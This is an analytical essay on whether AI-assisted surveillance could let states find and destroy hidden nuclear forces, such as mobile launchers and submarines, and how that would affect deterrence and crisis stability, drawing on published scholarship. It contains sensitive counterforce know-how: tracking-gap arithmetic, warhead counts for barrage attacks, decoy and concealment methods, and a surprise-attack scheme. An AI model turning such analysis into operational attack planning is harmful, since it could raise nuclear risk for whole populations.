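# How AI-enabled intelligence could affect nuclear deterrence and the global nuclear order

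## How nuclear deterrence depends on intelligence

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Each bases part of its security on beliefs about how many weapons its rivals have, where they keep them, and whether they are about to fire them. Governments form those beliefs through intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and interpretation of information about an adversary. Artificial intelligence now does some of this work, and specialists disagree about whether that makes nuclear war more or less likely.

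The nine nuclear-armed states have large arsenals, but most of their warheads are not ready to fire. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and 4,012 of those were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more.

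### Retaliation, and how forces survive to carry it out

A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons, usually to destroy its nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation with whatever weapons survive. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces and their command, rather than its cities, counterforce. A government has no sane reason to strike first if it believes its victim could still do unbearable damage in return. A state has a "secure" second strike if enough of its weapons are sure to survive to do that damage. A first strike between two such states would be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

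Owning powerful weapons is not enough to deter an attack. In 1941 the US military hoped that a fleet of B-17 bombers at Clark Air Base in the Philippines would deter Japan, and parked them wing tip to wing tip so they could take off quickly. The lecture notes in NuclearPolicy101's *Deterrence* (2025) argue that the bombers made an attractive target and that their vulnerability tempted Japan to strike first.

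Nuclear weapons suit deterrence better than those bombers did. In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, the political scientist Daryl Press argues that nuclear weapons are easy to hide because they are small, and easy to deliver because missile defences let some through. He adds that they are so destructive that an attacker who misses even a few may face catastrophe. People disagree about how certain retaliation must be. Those Press calls optimists think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will deter most rational leaders. Pessimists want retaliation assured, because they think deterrence has to hold on the worst day, against someone enraged or desperate. Nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists about their own forces. China was the exception for years, but Press thinks it has now sided with them too.

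Forces survive an attack through hardening, numbers and hiding. Hardening means putting a missile in a concrete silo, or an aircraft under a reinforced shelter, so that only a close hit destroys it. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's explosive yield, so halving a missile's typical miss distance helps an attacker as much as an eightfold increase in yield. Improved accuracy has therefore made hardening less effective. According to Press, the most advanced American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a median miss distance of 183 metres; by 2010 the average for American missiles was 90 to 120 metres. Press calculates that two Minuteman III warheads aimed at one Russian silo had roughly a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now.

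Having more weapons helps a state deter an attack because the attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them. If an attacker has a 96 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 silos, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, four silos survive on average and the chance of destroying all 100 is under 2 per cent.

Concrete and numbers give silos some protection even if an enemy knows exactly where each one is. Hiding works only while the enemy does not know where the weapons are. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles, survive by moving and staying hidden, and missile submarines survive in much the same way. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so their crews need enough warning to disperse them or take off.

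States combine these methods differently. The table lists the main forces of five states, based on Kristensen and Korda, the 80,000 Hours interview, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the same yearbook.

| State | On land | At sea | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minuteman III missiles in silos | Ohio-class submarines | Long-range bombers, including the B-2A |
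| Russia | Yars missiles, in silos and on mobile launchers | Borei-class submarines | Long-range bombers |
| China | Missiles on mobile launchers and in three new silo fields | Type 094 submarines | An air-launched ballistic missile, shown in 2025; a new bomber in development |
| United Kingdom | None | Submarines, its whole force at present | Plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry US bombs |
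| France | None | Submarines | Rafale aircraft with cruise missiles |

The United States has no road-mobile missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed alongside Lalwani, attributed this to politics, saying Americans would not accept nuclear weapons being driven around their cities. Press recommends that a state have both hardened and mobile weapons, because an attacker must then solve separate problems at once, and the hunt for the mobile ones may take long enough to alert the defender.

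### Warning and targeting

In nuclear deterrence, states use intelligence to determine whether they are under attack (warning) and where their adversaries' weapons are (targeting).

A state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders to the forces. Satellites and radars look for missiles in flight, officers judge what the sensors report, leaders decide, and the order travels to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft. A break anywhere in that chain can disable weapons that are themselves undamaged. Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, points out that even temporarily delaying the warning, the decision or the order may give an attacker's other weapons enough time to arrive and destroy the missiles. Press also guesses that the United States has only a few dozen critical NC3 sites, compared with hundreds of targets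 connected with its missiles, submarines and bombers.

Some states have prepared to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. An attacker who expects this knows that the silos may be empty by the time the warheads reach them. But Pollack, an analyst at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, told a physics audience in 2017 that a false warning could start a war. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes an inadvertent nuclear conflict as one that begins when a state misreads an event, such as a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction, as a sign of attack or a provocation.

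A rival may feel threatened by intelligence gathered for targeting, even in peacetime. By 1961, satellite photographs and other sources had given the United States detailed knowledge of where the Soviet Union kept its long-range nuclear forces. "We had a highly confident first strike," the White House aide Carl Kaysen later said, as quoted in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019). In early 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin Crisis the previous summer. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), the news appears to have raised fears that Washington was eager to use its advantage, and it contributed to Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba.

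Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied wholly on pre-emption, which means striking first in the belief that the enemy is about to strike. From the early 1970s, Acton reports, Soviet planners added options to launch on warning and to retaliate after absorbing an attack, though pre-emption seems to have remained possible. Leaders who can see whether missiles are coming have less need to act on a guess, and their rivals have less reason to fear that they will. It is hard to say how much of the change came from better warning, because Soviet weapons were also becoming harder to destroy in those years.

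Information about where an enemy's weapons are sometimes also serves as a kind of warning. In August 1978, after two Soviet missile submarines moved unusually close to the American east coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

### First-strike, crisis and strategic stability

The American economist Thomas Schelling described in 1958 how fear of this sort can reinforce itself. A homeowner meets a burglar at night, and both have guns. Each would prefer the burglar simply to leave. But the homeowner may shoot for fear that the burglar will, the burglar knows this and has more reason to shoot, and the homeowner knows that too. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. An advantage in going first that is too small to justify violence by itself can become decisive as each side guesses what the other expects.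 Herman Kahn, another strategist of the period, thought the remedy was secure forces. In a passage that the Hudson Institute reproduces, he argued that a state which does not fear for its weapons can hold back, and that its enemy, knowing this, can relax as well.

This line of thought has produced three terms for stability, which writers do not distinguish clearly. The narrowest is first-strike stability, which concerns the technical balance of forces. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines it as the condition in which, in a crisis, each superpower believes that the other has no motive for striking first. The study formalises this by comparing the cost of striking first with the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike. If a first strike would destroy most of the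 enemy's weapons, going first costs far less than going second, and a frightened leader has a reason to strike. If most weapons on both sides would survive, the two costs are close and a leader gains little by going first.

Kent and colleagues found no undue instability in the American and Soviet forces of 1988. They also warned that cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how states base them matter more than the total. Kent and Thaler (1990) used the same method in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that nationwide missile defences, deployed in competition with the other superpower's missiles, generally erode stability. A defence that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles a victim has left after a first strike, which makes striking first look safer.

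Crisis stability also depends on the people making decisions. Acton considers a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. First-strike stability is necessary for this but not sufficient, because emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication can also push a leader to act. Cold War analysts concentrated on silos and accuracy partly because they could measure them. Some also tried to model the decision-makers, as Davis (1989) did in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*. Acton adds that a state in fear of attack might fire a few nuclear weapons to scare the other side into backing down, and considers this a much more likely danger than an attempt to disarm the enemy.

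Even defensive steps can make a crisis worse. A state that fears for its arsenal may send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons or switch on its wartime communications. Press notes that an adversary may read these steps as signs of imminent nuclear use and strike first.

Strategic stability is the broadest and least settled of the three terms. Edward Warner, a Pentagon representative in the talks on the New START arms treaty, identified three increasingly broad uses: the absence of incentives to strike first or build more weapons, the absence of war between nuclear-armed states, and general peace and harmony. Acton prefers a narrow meaning, in which a relationship is stable if neither state has a reason, real or imagined, to change how it builds, deploys or uses its forces for fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba count as instability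 on this definition, although nobody fired them. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses a wider meaning: a balance of capabilities and intentions that states perceive as stable, so that none needs to start or escalate a war, though one may still do so deliberately.

Critics have long objected that this vocabulary misplaces the causes of war. Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter complained in 1988 that it treats a misunderstanding about who might attack as the main motive for attacking. Acton grants that politics causes wars. Crisis stability rests on a narrower claim, that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better if nobody feels pressure to use nuclear weapons for fear of being second. That seems right, and it limits what any argument about technology can establish. Better sensors may make a crisis worse or easier to survive,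 but they are unlikely to start one on their own.

### The nuclear order

Deterrence operates within the nuclear order, scholars' term for the treaties, institutions, force postures and habits of restraint that limit the spread and use of nuclear weapons. Its main treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. In the treaty's central bargain, the nuclear-armed members agree to move towards disarmament and the other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons.

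The global nuclear order is in poor condition. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

Arms treaties also supply information, so their decline directly affects intelligence. New START declarations provided official figures on Russian and American deployments, and Kristensen and Korda note that public debate no longer has this source. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and in March 2026 France announced that it would stop too. Korda, speaking for SIPRI, said that one can no longer assume leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear-armed states will receive accurate data in a crisis. States that learn less from each other's declarations have to rely more on their own sensors and analysts.

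### What AI does in intelligence work

The most common task is detection. For example, engineers train a program on many satellite pictures that people have labelled as showing a missile launcher or not, until it can score how likely a new picture is to show one. The same method can detect the faint noise of a submarine's machinery in underwater recordings. Someone has to choose the score above which the program flags a picture or recording. Lowering this threshold finds more launchers but also flags more lorries by mistake.

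Sensor fusion means combining data from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of what objects are present and where they are. A submarine may make a little noise, disturb the magnetic field with its steel hull and leave a slight wake that satellite radar might pick up, but each of these clues is weak evidence on its own. Suppose that each clue is four times as likely to appear if a submarine is present than if it is not, and that the clues are independent. Together they multiply the odds by 64. If the odds that a submarine was in that patch of sea were about 1 to 1,000 before, they are now about 1 to 16, which is enough to justify another search but not an attack.

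There are never enough satellites, drones or ships to watch everything, but programs can direct sensors to the places where another look would be most useful. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Office of Naval Research project that sought to build datasets about the ocean and to use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, to outperform people at tracking.

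Other programs learn the routine of a base or a stretch of road and alert an analyst to anomalies, such as a convoy that leaves at an unusual hour. These programs suit the way the United States has long hunted submarines and mobile missiles. Press writes that it began by watching in peacetime to learn the adversary's patrol areas, preferred routes and communication habits. Finally, large language models, which produce text, can translate messages and condense many reports into a page for an analyst or a minister.

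The training data for these programs is better for targeting than for warning. Launchers and submarines regularly go on exercises and patrols, which provide new examples each time. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so, as Horowitz observes, engineers would have to train a warning program on simulated attacks.

How much of this is used in NC3 is largely secret. Kristensen and Korda think AI clearly now helps develop and operate many NC3 systems. They write that it is currently assumed to help mainly with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of nuclear forces, and not with targeting, crisis advice or launch authority.

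### The arguments about AI

People who accept most of these facts still draw very different conclusions from them. Some argue that if AI allows a state to find an adversary's mobile launchers and submarines, which rely on hiding to survive, the adversary may fear a disarming attack. In a crisis, it may then disperse its forces, loosen control over them or fire first. It might do so out of fear even if its weapons remained hidden.

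Another argument is that leaders could launch a mistaken first strike if an adversary falsified or blocked the intelligence they rely on, or if they merely suspected that it had. *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (Favaro, 2021), a King's College London study based on a survey of experts, ranks technologies that distort information first among the nuclear dangers it lists. A related worry is that a warning program could make an error without any enemy interference, and officers with minutes to decide could trust it over their own judgement.

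Some analysts warn that in a conventional war, AI could help armies find and hit targets so fast that they accidentally strike nuclear forces or nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. But AI might also catch errors that tired people miss, give leaders more reliable warning and more time to think, and help inspectors check that states are keeping to their treaties.

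## Whether AI could locate mobile missiles and submarines

To destroy a hidden missile, an attacker has to detect it, tell it from decoys and ordinary traffic, track it, pass its position to a weapon, and hit it before it moves again. The attacker has to do this to nearly every launcher and submarine at nearly the same time, because any that survive can retaliate. AI would therefore end the safety of hidden weapons only if it improved all of these steps, including some that have little to do with computing.

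Even a small failure rate at each step greatly reduces the chance of destroying a whole force of launchers. If an attacker succeeds at each of the five steps 99 times in 100, the chance of completing all five against one launcher is about 95 per cent. Against 100 launchers, if each attack succeeds or fails independently, five survive on average and the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. To raise the chance against a single launcher to 99 per cent, each step has to work about 998 times in 1,000. One launcher then survives on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 37 per cent.

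Real failures would probably come in clusters. Camouflage that worked against the attacker's software at one site would work at many, while breaking the defender's codes might expose the whole force. If "95 per cent" meant that the entire system worked on 95 days out of 100, an attack would destroy every target on those days and none on the other five, and the attacker might not know which kind of day it was.

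### Lieber and Press's case

The best-known argument that hiding is getting harder comes from Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that new technology is undermining states' ability to hide and protect their arsenals. Their firmest numbers concern accuracy, which has improved even more for submarine missiles than for the Minuteman missiles discussed earlier. In a summary for physicists, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), they estimate that one warhead from an American submarine had less than a 10 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985, and would have about an 80 per cent chance now. (Their policy brief of the year before, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the current figure at 90.)

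Lieber and Press then modelled an attack on 200 silos with two warheads aimed at each. They found that 42 silos would have survived in 1985, but that a comparable attack in 2018 could destroy them all. Accuracy alone does not explain the 2018 result, because two warheads that each had an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo would leave about eight of the 200 standing if their failures were independent. The attack presumably destroys the remaining silos because, as they also describe, American crews can now reassign targets within minutes, so a spare missile can replace one that fails.

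Accuracy also lets planners aim more warheads at each target, because fewer near misses mean less dust. A near miss used to throw up a cloud of dust within six to eight seconds, which could wreck the warheads coming in behind it. But accuracy doesn't help against a launcher whose position is unknown.

Lieber and Press say that sensors now operate from more kinds of platform, detect more kinds of signal, observe for longer, produce sharper pictures and transmit them faster. The first American spy satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across and dropped their film to Earth in canisters. Commercial satellites can now make out objects one foot across and transmit their pictures almost at once. Lieber and Press used commercial mapping software to model the search for mobile missiles in North Korea. They found that existing American radar satellites could image the roads around its missile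 bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the whole road network indefinitely. The model left out cameras in orbit, ground sensors and allied satellites, all of which would make the missiles easier to find.

However, North Korea is a small country with weak air defences. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, notes that Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that these results do not carry over directly to Russia or China. Carr and MacDonald (2018) objected in a letter that Lieber and Press listed only sensor trends that favoured the seekers, without weighing them against what the hiders might do. Lieber and Press replied that countermeasures can work but require money and skill, so hiding will be easier for rich countries than for poor ones. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that a new era has begun for every country.

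The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all sharply increasing their investment in finding these missiles.

### Detecting and recognising a launcher

Satellite images of the ground are now plentiful. According to Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, the company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites that could photograph a given place at half-metre resolution about six times a day, and it planned to increase this to 30. More than 150 smaller Planet satellites photographed the entire Earth daily, but at four-metre resolution, which makes a large launcher only a few pixels long. AI's clearest contribution is that it can examine every image, which nobody could employ enough analysts to do.

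AI can analyse only the images that satellites manage to take. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both about 30 per cent of the time on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time for 64 of the year's 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous satellite photography should not seriously threaten a nuclear force.

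Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes that a satellite collects along its path into a detailed picture, and it works best on stationary objects. Moving-target radar detects vehicles by the slight shift in frequency of their echoes, so it loses a launcher that stops. Tracking a launcher as it moves and stops therefore requires both types of radar, and a way to confirm that the vehicle that stopped in the moving-target data is the same one that appears in the synthetic aperture image.

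Wide radar coverage from satellites used to be far too expensive. Fetter and Sankaran recount that in 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. It would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years, but could have taken detailed pictures of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have required 88 satellites, with each extra one costing roughly $1 billion.

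The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites for $5–10 million each, but each one can search only about a hundredth of the area per orbit that one of those large satellites would have covered. Matching that coverage takes a hundred of them, which cost between $500 million and $1 billion, so the price of searching a given area has fallen by half at most. Operators gain more from spreading the hundred satellites around the planet, which shortens the gaps between passes. Fetter and Sankaran think that a fleet of several hundred or more could keep the whole planet under persistent watch.

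The searcher must then recognise the launcher. During the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of lorries on Soviet roads. AI would not help if the pictures showed no difference between them.

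Even a good recognition program can produce more false detections than correct ones when its targets are rare. Suppose that 100 launchers are travelling among 200,000 lorries, and that a program recognises 99 of the launchers but mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. It would flag 299 vehicles, 200 of them lorries. The attacker must then quickly check all 299 again or waste warheads on lorries.

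Most launchers are much easier to recognise than that Soviet prototype. Long and Green (2015) note in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons and could use only certain roads. It also travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle carrying a field kitchen, and at least one guard vehicle. The crews communicate by radio. A program that learns which vehicles and transmissions appear together can use all of this information, even when no single image is conclusive.

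### Keeping track of it

An hour-old photograph of a mobile launcher shows an attacker only where to start searching. In Lieber and Press's North Korean model, 90 minutes may pass between radar images, long enough for a launcher moving at 40 km/h to travel 60 kilometres. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a grant proposal on this problem, argues that writers on the subject have played down gaps of tens of minutes, which would give launchers repeated chances to move tens of kilometres undetected. Satellites also follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can wait for a gap in coverage before moving. Lieber and Press accept this, but say that growing constellations make such timing harder.

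Lost contacts also accumulate. If a hunter has a 99 per cent chance of finding the right vehicle again after each 90-minute gap, it keeps unbroken track of only about 85 launchers in 100 over the 16 gaps in a day. It has to find the other 15 again while still following the rest.

Thomas MacDonald's MIT doctoral thesis (2021) models this problem in the most detail. MacDonald designed several constellations of radar satellites and ran repeated random simulations to see how often they detected launchers. MacDonald then used models to estimate how uncertain an attacker would be about each launcher's position and to plan attacks on forces resembling those of a strong and a weaker nuclear power. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that several cheap or already available countermeasures could defeat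 the tracking.

A later paper by MacDonald extended the analysis to several kinds of sensor working together. According to CISAC's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), an announcement of a talk at Stanford University, the paper argues that earlier scholars implicitly assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. It also argues that simple changes in how crews operate would keep mobile missiles safe today, and that technical countermeasures could do so in the near future.

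This is the best direct answer to Lieber and Press about land-based forces, but it assumes that the side hiding its weapons is competent, which has not always been true. In 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, whom Long and Green quote, described Soviet bombers as "sitting ducks" because none were on alert and crews needed six to eight hours just to load them. MacDonald's cost estimate for the satellites could also change. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger pimpale argues that AI could cut the cost of large constellations by orders of magnitude by automating much of the design and engineering work. The post expects this in the mid-2030s. The software now looks likely to be ready sooner than that, but the factories may take longer.

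Much of the debate concerns China, which has a large territory and fewer weapons than Russia. Li Bin (2007) of Tsinghua University assessed how the United States might find Chinese mobile missiles and, according to Long and Green, concluded that tracking them with space-based radar was uncertain at best. Riqiang Wu's *Living with Uncertainty* (2020) modelled hypothetical attacks on China's arsenal and argued that China had long relied more on an attacker's doubts about finding every missile than on confidence that most would survive. China has since built many more missiles, which makes destroying them all harder however good the sensors are.

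Long and Green object that Li considered only space-based radar. The United States can also intercept radio messages, fly stealthy drones and plant sensors beside roads. Some of these sensors, small enough to pass for rocks, detect vehicles by sound, vibration, heat or magnetism. The Real Time Regional Gateway, an American system first used in Iraq, combined radio intercepts from the ground, aircraft and satellites to locate a telephone while its owner was speaking. Over months, such sources can reveal where launchers usually go, which greatly narrows the search in a crisis.

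How well this worked against the Soviet Union is still secret. In July 1985 a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to an official history, the programme had to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. Even meeting that standard would have left 25 to 50 of every 100 launchers intact. Long and Green find signs of at least some success in intercepting the missiles' communications, but the two relevant pages of the official history are blacked out.

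Sceptics often cite the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without one confirmed kill. Long and Green call this a poor comparison. The United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, the launchers were much smaller than an SS-25, and pilots carrying conventional bombs took few risks to reach them. Iraqi units also communicated by landline and courier, leaving little to intercept. A nuclear-armed state could communicate the same way, but Long and Green think few would want to, since it would slow orders and cut crews off if an attack destroyed the lines.

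### Hitting it before it moves

Land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, according to Fetter and Sankaran, and cruise missiles take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. A launcher driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within an area of about 560 square kilometres after 20 minutes, but only 35 square kilometres after five. The area grows with the square of both time and speed, so doubling the launcher's speed quadruples the area the attacker must cover.

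An attacker can try to blanket the area with warheads. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the larger circle takes at least 20 warheads and the smaller one takes three. At 20 warheads each, 100 launchers would require 2,000, about half the warheads that the nine nuclear-armed states have deployed. The attacker needs fewer if a launcher has to stay on a single road. Fetter and Sankaran estimate several to a dozen warheads in that case, and at least several dozen if the launcher can switch roads or drive across country.

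AI can shorten the delay between detecting a mobile launcher and firing at it. If analysts, commanders and targeting crews take 20 minutes to act on an image and the missile then flies for 20, the launcher has had 40 minutes to move and could be anywhere within about 2,230 square kilometres. If software cuts the first delay to one minute, the area falls to about 620 square kilometres, but software cannot shorten the missile's flight. Speeding up this work is also hard. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could reliably combine so much surveillance data and deliver it in time to act on it.

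The alternative is to correct the warhead's course in flight. Today's ballistic missile warheads cannot steer after the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch, although engineers have known since the 1970s how to build ones that can. Fetter and Sankaran report that the United States has not fitted its nuclear missiles with receivers for new instructions in flight because of the worry that they might also accept false ones. A stealth bomber or armed drone that was already overhead could strike within minutes, if it survived the air defences. During the Cold War, there were real doubts about whether the B-2 bomber could survive Soviet air defences.

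A surprise attack in peacetime would avoid most of these difficulties. pimpale observes that Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons at known locations, and that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes. The attacker would still have to deal with any submarines at sea and any launchers away from their garrisons. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"* (2017), physicist Frank von Hippel noted that Russia was already keeping a larger share of its submarines at sea and its mobile missiles in the field. pimpale's scheme depends on missile defences, including about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, to stop whatever survives.

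### Decoys, concealment and deception

Crews can interfere with every step. Nets and radar-absorbing covers make a launcher harder to detect, and dummy launchers make it less likely that a detected launcher is real. According to the Arms Control Association's *Advances in North Korea's Missile Program and What Comes Next*, North Korea constantly moves its launchers, including in and out of caves, tunnels and warehouses. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes the many electronic warfare systems Russia uses to protect its mobile missiles. Crews can also hinder eavesdroppers by transmitting in short bursts or using landlines. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple to deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. Generative AI could create realistic traffic for the decoys to transmit.

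States trying to hide their forces can also attack the satellites that track them. Fetter and Sankaran report that Russian and Chinese analysts have discussed this as a way to stop the United States from tracking mobile targets. Large constellations are much harder to disable than a few big satellites, because an attacker would have to destroy many and the owner could launch replacements. *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, an article in *International Security*, argues that analysts overstate the Chinese threat to American satellites. If so, states should not rely on attacking satellites to keep their forces hidden.

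Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may do more for deception than for detection. There is good reason to think so, because a recognition program is trained on examples, and the state hiding its weapons chooses which examples the enemy gets. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises. The enemy's software would then have to deal with the real nets, decoys and radio habits for the first time in the days before a nuclear war, with no time to correct its mistakes. A state that understands the software could also plant misleading examples years ahead.

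The hunter can also use AI against decoys. Dummy launchers may cool too fast at night or leave the wrong tracks, and a program that compares data from many sensors might detect these differences. But the hunter must tell real launchers from dummies in nearly every case, because the hider can have most of its launchers found and still keep enough missiles to retaliate. This favours the hider if both sides are about equally skilled. That advantage may not protect a poor country with few launchers, little territory and a rich enemy.

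Even rich countries have to work at hiding their missile launchers. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) treats it as an open question whether America's own conventional missile launchers would survive a war with China, and suggests that countering Chinese surveillance may prove crucial.

### Why submarines are harder to find

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radar waves within a few centimetres of the surface. Light travels further, but in most places not far enough to reveal a submarine at depth. Sound can cross whole oceans, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening for them.

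Passive sonar uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, to pick up the noise of a submarine's pumps, propeller and movement through the water. Computers separate the sound into frequencies and search for the steady tones of machinery among the sounds of waves, ships and whales. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. It can detect a silent submarine, but the pulse also reveals the sender's location.

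Ocean conditions sometimes make submarines easier to detect from far away. Sound travels quickly in warm surface water, more slowly in the colder water below, and faster again at greater depths, where the pressure is higher. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest and can stay trapped near it for hundreds of miles with little loss. Long and Green explain how the United States exploited this "deep sound channel" with SOSUS, a network of hydrophones on the seabed.

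If sound spreads out equally in all directions, making a submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts the distance at which a given sensor can detect it to a tenth. Each sensor then covers a hundredth of the area, so a navy needs about 100 times as many to cover the same area. Better software has the opposite effect. If an AI program can recognise a signal 6 decibels fainter, the detection range doubles and each sensor covers four times the area. Sound travels in more complicated ways in real oceans, but noise and processing still affect detection roughly like this.

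Other signs of a submarine can be detected only at close range. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft carry instruments that can measure the disturbance. Its strength falls to an eighth each time the distance doubles, so aircraft use it mostly to pinpoint a submarine after other methods have roughly located it.

A moving submarine also makes waves on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran examine whether radar satellites could detect them, drawing on Tom Stefanick's *Strategic Antisubmarine Warfare and Naval Strategy* (1987). A satellite might detect the 10 to 20 centimetre waves raised by a shallow, fast submarine, but only if the operator already knows where to concentrate the radar. The satellite's resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a wide area. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves. Sensors have improved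 since Stefanick wrote, but missile submarines can still travel slowly and at depth.

AI could combine these faint clues by multiplying the odds, as in the earlier fusion example, and send drones to check the likeliest places. It could also keep a group of underwater drones listening for months. If the drones lose contact with a submarine, the search area grows quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres after an hour, and within about 155,000 after a day. A navy that rarely detects an enemy's quietest submarines also has few recordings of them for training a program to recognise their sound.

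### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

Submarines can be found, as American forces showed during the Cold War. Early Soviet missile submarines carried short-range missiles, so to threaten the United States they had to cross the Atlantic, passing through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. According to Long and Green, SOSUS gave American forces a rough position there, and attack submarines and aircraft then closed in. A quiet American submarine could sometimes follow a Soviet one for its entire patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft often found the target again. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times.

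Experts outside the navy had thought that no navy could secretly follow an entire fleet for long. The physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable". Yet Lieber and Press, citing Long and Green among others, say that the United States at times followed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol.

The Soviet Union responded in the 1970s with its Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. The submarines no longer had to pass through the Greenland–Iceland gap, and the Soviet navy could guard them in protected areas called bastions. Much of this water was too shallow for the deep sound channel, so SOSUS was less useful there. The Americans built ships that towed long strings of hydrophones, developed sensor networks that they could lay quickly near the bastions, and tried to detect submarines as they left port. They also reportedly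 tapped Soviet naval cables under the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, which gave them information on patrol timing and tactics that sonar could not have provided.

Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the navy could identify Soviet submarines individually by hull number and do something "quite serious" to the force at short notice. This was his own judgment, and nobody tested it. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked in any given year. Their evidence shows that a determined navy, helped by good geography and an opponent with noisy submarines, found submarines that outside experts thought were safe.

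### Whether that success could be repeated

Lieber and Press use this history to argue that submarines may become vulnerable again. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that the history does not show this for American submarines. They say Lieber and Press assume that further advances in listening and data processing will help those hunting submarines, as earlier advances did, and ignore the limits set by physics. Any argument that the American fleet is in danger should start from the greatest distance at which an enemy could detect one of its submarines, which neither Lieber and Press nor their main source estimates.

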